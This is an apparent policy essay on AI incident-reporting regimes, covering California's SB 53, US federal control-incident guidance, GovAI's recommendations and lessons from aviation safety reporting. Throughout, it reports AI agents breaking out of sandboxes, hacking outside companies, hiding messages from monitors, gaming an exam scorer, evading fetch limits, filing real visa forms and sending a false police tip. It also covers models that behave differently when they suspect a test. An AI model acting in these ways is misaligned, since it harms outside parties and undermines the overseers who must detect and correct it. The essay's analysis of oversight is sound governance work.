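The Next Web reports that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The investigations would be an early test of the Commission's new powers, and probably of the research exemption.

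Both American cases depend largely on the difference between what companies said about safety and what they did. Compulsory frameworks make such cases easier because investigators can check what a company did against what it promised in writing, but they also give company lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible.

### Can governments verify what companies report?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, makes the best case for laws like SB 53. It argues that detailed rules may soon be out of date, so the state should let developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them. Public bodies would then check the companies' claims, and legislators would use the findings to write better laws.

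According to the study, California still needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and SB 53 is likely to be only a beginning. Several contributors have since taken jobs with organisations that the law affects: one at Anthropic, one at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, at OpenAI. This may simply reflect how few people understand the subject, but that shortage also makes independent checking harder.

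So far, California's law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The developer writes the framework, decides which internal risks to assess and judges whether an event is a critical safety incident. The emergency office reads the reports it receives. The public learned about the July breach only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it, which SB 53 did not require.

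In the law's favour, a company that conceals an incident now risks more than bad publicity, and employees in certain jobs can report it. Transparency laws also left OpenAI free to fix its monitoring within weeks, without waiting for an agency to approve the changes. Detailed containment rules written in 2025 might have covered only the sandbox and not the messages agents exchange on a package server.

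A broader definition of an incident would preserve these advantages. The legislature could delete the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the clause on loss of control and require a report whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission. That would cover the break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It probably wouldn't overwhelm the emergency office, since Anthropic found only four break-ins when it searched about 481 million transcripts.

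Even under a wider definition, developers could not report incidents they fail to notice. Anthropic, for example, missed one of its break-ins when it first searched its own records. An auditor with access to the transcripts might have found it sooner, but even Illinois will not require large developers to hire one until 2028.

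## US federal guidance on detecting and reporting rogue agents

After an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes both delays and notes that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events.

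The federal government has so far responded mainly with advice. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

### What counts as a control incident

The terms "control incident" and "near miss" come from the guidance. A control incident occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, significantly breaches its operator's oversight or limits, whether those limits are explicit or implicit. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as having "real-world impacts", but the guidance does not require any effect outside the company.

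Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes an incident with no victim, in which Claude models used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool they use to fetch web pages. California's SB 53 does not cover an event like this. Under the federal definition it could be a control incident, because the operator had set a limit and the models evaded it.

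The agencies leave out attacks by outsiders because the remedy is different. An ordinary cyber incident is an attack on a computer system, while a control incident starts with the AI system itself. Suppose a shopkeeper's agent pays a fake invoice. If the invoice contained hidden instructions, the shopkeeper needs to find the swindler and protect the agent from such tricks. If nobody told the agent to pay, the fault is in the agent, and other copies of it may do the same thing. Counting both kinds together would make it hard to tell whether a drop in incidents came from better-behaved models or less criminal activity.

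This distinction is weak because the cause may be unknown at first. Hugging Face, for example, could not initially tell whether a person had directed the agents that attacked it. So it makes sense to report the event before classifying it.

### The ten practices, from preparation to public reporting

The agencies group the practices into five stages. The Hugging Face breach shows what each stage is for:

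| Stage | What the developer should do | What happened at OpenAI in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1 and 2) | Set limits on agents, decide how to rate and handle incidents, and hold drills | Staff had no rule for when an alert should stop a test |
| Detect (3 and 4) | Watch for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work | Nobody noticed the agents' second message board |
| Respond (5 and 6) | Keep the evidence, work out what the agents did and stop them | Rebuilding the package server erased the agents' messages |
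| Recover (7) | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Tests resumed within two days, before anyone knew why the agents had behaved this way |
| Report (8 to 10) | Tell the affected parties, the government and the public | OpenAI went public a day after finding Hugging Face's credentials |

OpenAI did best at the last stage. Most of its failures came earlier, so a rule that covered only reporting would have missed them.

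Preparation includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the developer. If Hugging Face had known whom to call on 13 July, OpenAI might have traced the attack a week sooner. But unless all developers share one channel, it is of little use to a victim who doesn't know whose agent attacked it.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) lists tamper-resistant logs, a root cause analysis and a written review after the incident as evidence. The logs have to resist tampering because the agent may be able to reach them, as OpenAI's agents reached the credentials for the company's monitoring tool. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the guidance also asks senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they have heard the risks. In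 July, that would have given somebody with the authority to refuse a say in the decision to restart.

The agencies warn developers not to rely only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies now rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because there is too much data for people to read. Anthropic, for example, searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins, which would take about 4,000 people a full year to read at one minute each. People can still investigate alerts and test a monitor by planting bad behaviour in the records to see whether it raises an alarm.

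The guidance also recommends independent auditors. Johnson reports a complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on small non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established security firms as well. Security firms know how to trace an intruder through a network, while METR's researchers could explain why the agents tried to fool the exam's scorer.

### Twenty visa applications

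Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

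Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, and the definition supports him. Nobody told the model to use the live site, and the practice form marked the limits of its task. It is less clear that the word "significant" in the definition applies. Anthropic says that this and the other cases it disclosed had minimal impact, and an incomplete form that nobody processes does little harm. But the agencies treat the amount of harm as a matter of severity, which matters more for how a developer should respond than for whether an incident took place. Even if the applications were too trivial to count as incidents, they would be near misses, since a more complete form might have reached a visa officer.

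The application in May was a warning. A developer that noticed it and fixed the practice page could have prevented the 19 in August.

### A false tip to the police

The other case is harder to classify. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells, to make up sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact details blank.

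Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions from Anthropic's report. The instructions barred the model from buying things, opening or using accounts, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A developer could therefore argue that the model followed its instructions.

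The federal definition's reference to implicit limits deals with this argument, because no reasonable operator wants its agent to invent evidence in a murder case. The agencies also list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident. Still, a developer can decide afterwards what its unstated limits were, which is a reason to have an outsider check how it classifies events.

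The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Hoefer says the police were notified in early October. Anthropic published its report on 9 October, so the police probably heard between three and 11 days after the company found the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable", although the tip had gone to spam and no detective had acted on it.

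Roughly nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by at most eight days, whereas a reliable weekly search of the logs would have shortened it by more than two months. The delay was not unusual. *Governance First*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Frantz Ward, notes that the earliest of the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April. Reporting rules usually count the deadline from discovery because nobody can report what they do not know, but this lets a company delay reporting by rarely searching its logs. A rule could also require developers to search their logs at set intervals.

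Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### The White House's demand

The White House's Super Intelligence Force made its demand for immediate disclosure on 9 October, the day Anthropic published these cases. It also told developers to cooperate with law enforcement and called the requirement "not optional", according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). A few days later, the task force held its first formal meeting and asked Emil Michael, the War Department's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a way for developers to report incidents to federal officials. The process is meant to cover breaches, hacks and other incidents, so it is broader than the guidance, which appeared the day after the meeting.

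The demand on developers therefore sounds compulsory but has no clear law behind it, and the detailed guidance is voluntary. Companies may comply with the demand while they want the administration's goodwill. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord in September that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. But goodwill gives a company little reason to disclose a problem if it expects the disclosure to ruin the business.

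A binding federal rule on cyber incidents is further along. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure would have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. The rule would place the duty to report mainly on victims, who may not notice that they have been attacked.

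*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes stricter rules for developers. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write down its reasons for believing the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those reasons would be an incident, which the developer would have to report to the government within 24 hours of discovering it. An agency could then coordinate an emergency response and get the information it needed to find the cause. This definition would cover many warning signs that cause no damage. But it might not cover a research model that never leaves the company, because developers write down their reasons before public release.

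### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 paper by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends seven changes to state and European reporting rules. Two of them would require developers to report near misses and would extend the rules to models in training, testing and internal use, as well as models on sale. Together, these two changes would have covered what OpenAI's staff found on 27 June and 5 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

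An office that received near-miss reports one at a time would soon stop reading them because there would be so many. Some researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer, according to Johnson, and near misses must be even more common. If one in every 100,000 of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts contained a near miss (an invented rate), the company would have had about 4,800 to report.

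Serious incidents and near misses should probably be reported differently. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates formal notices to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Serious incidents need a formal notice within days. Most near misses could go into a regular exchange that gives counts of each type and a full account of the worst. Separating the two requires an agreed severity scale, which the three agencies list as future work.

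GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the July breach, but European rules do not require an outside investigation. METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's invitation and on the company's terms, whereas an investigator with legal powers could have set its own scope.

Another recommendation is more reliable attribution, which means identifying whose agent did something. Developers could have their agents identify themselves to the websites they visit, or keep records that let them answer quickly when a victim asks whether an agent was theirs. Self-identification would help with accidents like the visa applications. An agent trying to hide a break-in might remove that identification, so the developer's records matter more in that case.

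GovAI wants the rules to specify what data developers must preserve, so that those records aren't lost. After the July outage, for example, a rule could have required OpenAI to copy the agents' messages before rebuilding the server. Keeping data is easier to justify for internal tests, where it mostly belongs to the developer, than for customers' transcripts, which can contain secrets. Some customers also pay for agreements under which the developer keeps nothing.

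The brief also asks governments to encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from liability or penalties if it meets set conditions. Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix whatever failed, somebody would check that they had fixed it, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

The federal guidance covers near misses and events during training and tests, but only as advice. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. One of the ten practices is coordinating with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so it gives victims no right to be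 told about an incident.

### Candour and liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, when staff found out and which safeguards did not work. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information to prove what the company knew. Other developers learn the same lesson whether OpenAI writes that early signals "could have" or "should have" led to a faster response, but "should have" is much more useful to someone suing for negligence.

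Suppose a developer discovers a near miss that no outsider has noticed, and a frank report would cost it an expected $10 million in lawsuits and fines (all figures here are invented). If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the story comes out anyway and costs it $40 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $4 million, so the developer doesn't report the near miss.

Better attribution and preserved records could raise the chance of discovery to 30%. Staying silent would then cost the developer an expected $12 million, so it would report. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $2 million would also lead it to report, even if the chance of discovery stayed at 10%. Governments can do both, but starting with stronger records is safer because it takes nothing away from victims.

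### How aviation protects reports

American aviation has protected some safety reports since the 1970s. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines.

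Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licences. So since 1976 they have been able to report to NASA, which cannot punish them. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA an account within ten days. NASA returns a dated receipt, removes her name from the report and warns others if it reveals a danger. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it waives the penalty as long as the mistake was inadvertent and she has had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

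A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can use the facts its investigators collect.

Several parts of this would suit AI. Developers would report near misses more freely to a body that could not punish them. NIST could be that body. The White House's process, by contrast, began by demanding disclosure and threatening consequences. A short deadline would encourage early reports. Serious incidents would go to independent investigators, as GovAI recommends.

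Removing names would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. NASA receives reports from a very large number of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and anyone who read a report of 1,200 agents sharing a message board would know whose they were. The protection would have to come from limits on how courts and regulators may use a report. The case for forgiving a developer is also weaker, because it is a company that may have profited from the risk, while a pilot is an individual who could lose her career.

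The accident board's practice of separating conclusions from facts is the better model. A law could keep a developer's written analysis of its mistakes out of damages suits, while leaving the logs, alerts and dates available to victims. Developers would lose the protection if they reported late, lied or destroyed records. This protection is much narrower than the immunity Ball would give certified developers, because a victim could still sue and win. Companies would be tempted to put damaging facts only in the protected analysis, which is another reason to specify what data they must preserve.

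### Models that suspect a test

Monitoring can fail even at a company that takes it seriously. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring. Tests before release, the other main source of early warnings, are becoming harder to interpret because models often suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases.

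Suppose testers run such a model 1,000 times and it behaves well every time. In about 960 of those runs, it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Only the other 40 resemble ordinary use. If the model misbehaved 3% of the time when it did not suspect a test, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those 40 runs. Testers could therefore approve a model that would misbehave thousands of times once customers were using it.

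Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Its output also more often included suspicions that it was being tested than that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the test cannot show how much.

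A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also cause harm directly. In several of Anthropic's break-ins, the model attacked a real company while treating it as part of a simulation. A model that thinks everything is a test may act recklessly in the real world, even after behaving misleadingly well in the laboratory.

Developers can make tests more realistic, but more capable models may also get better at spotting tests. Developers can check test results against records of ordinary work by comparing how often a model breaks its limits in each. If the rate is much higher in ordinary work, they should stop relying on the tests.
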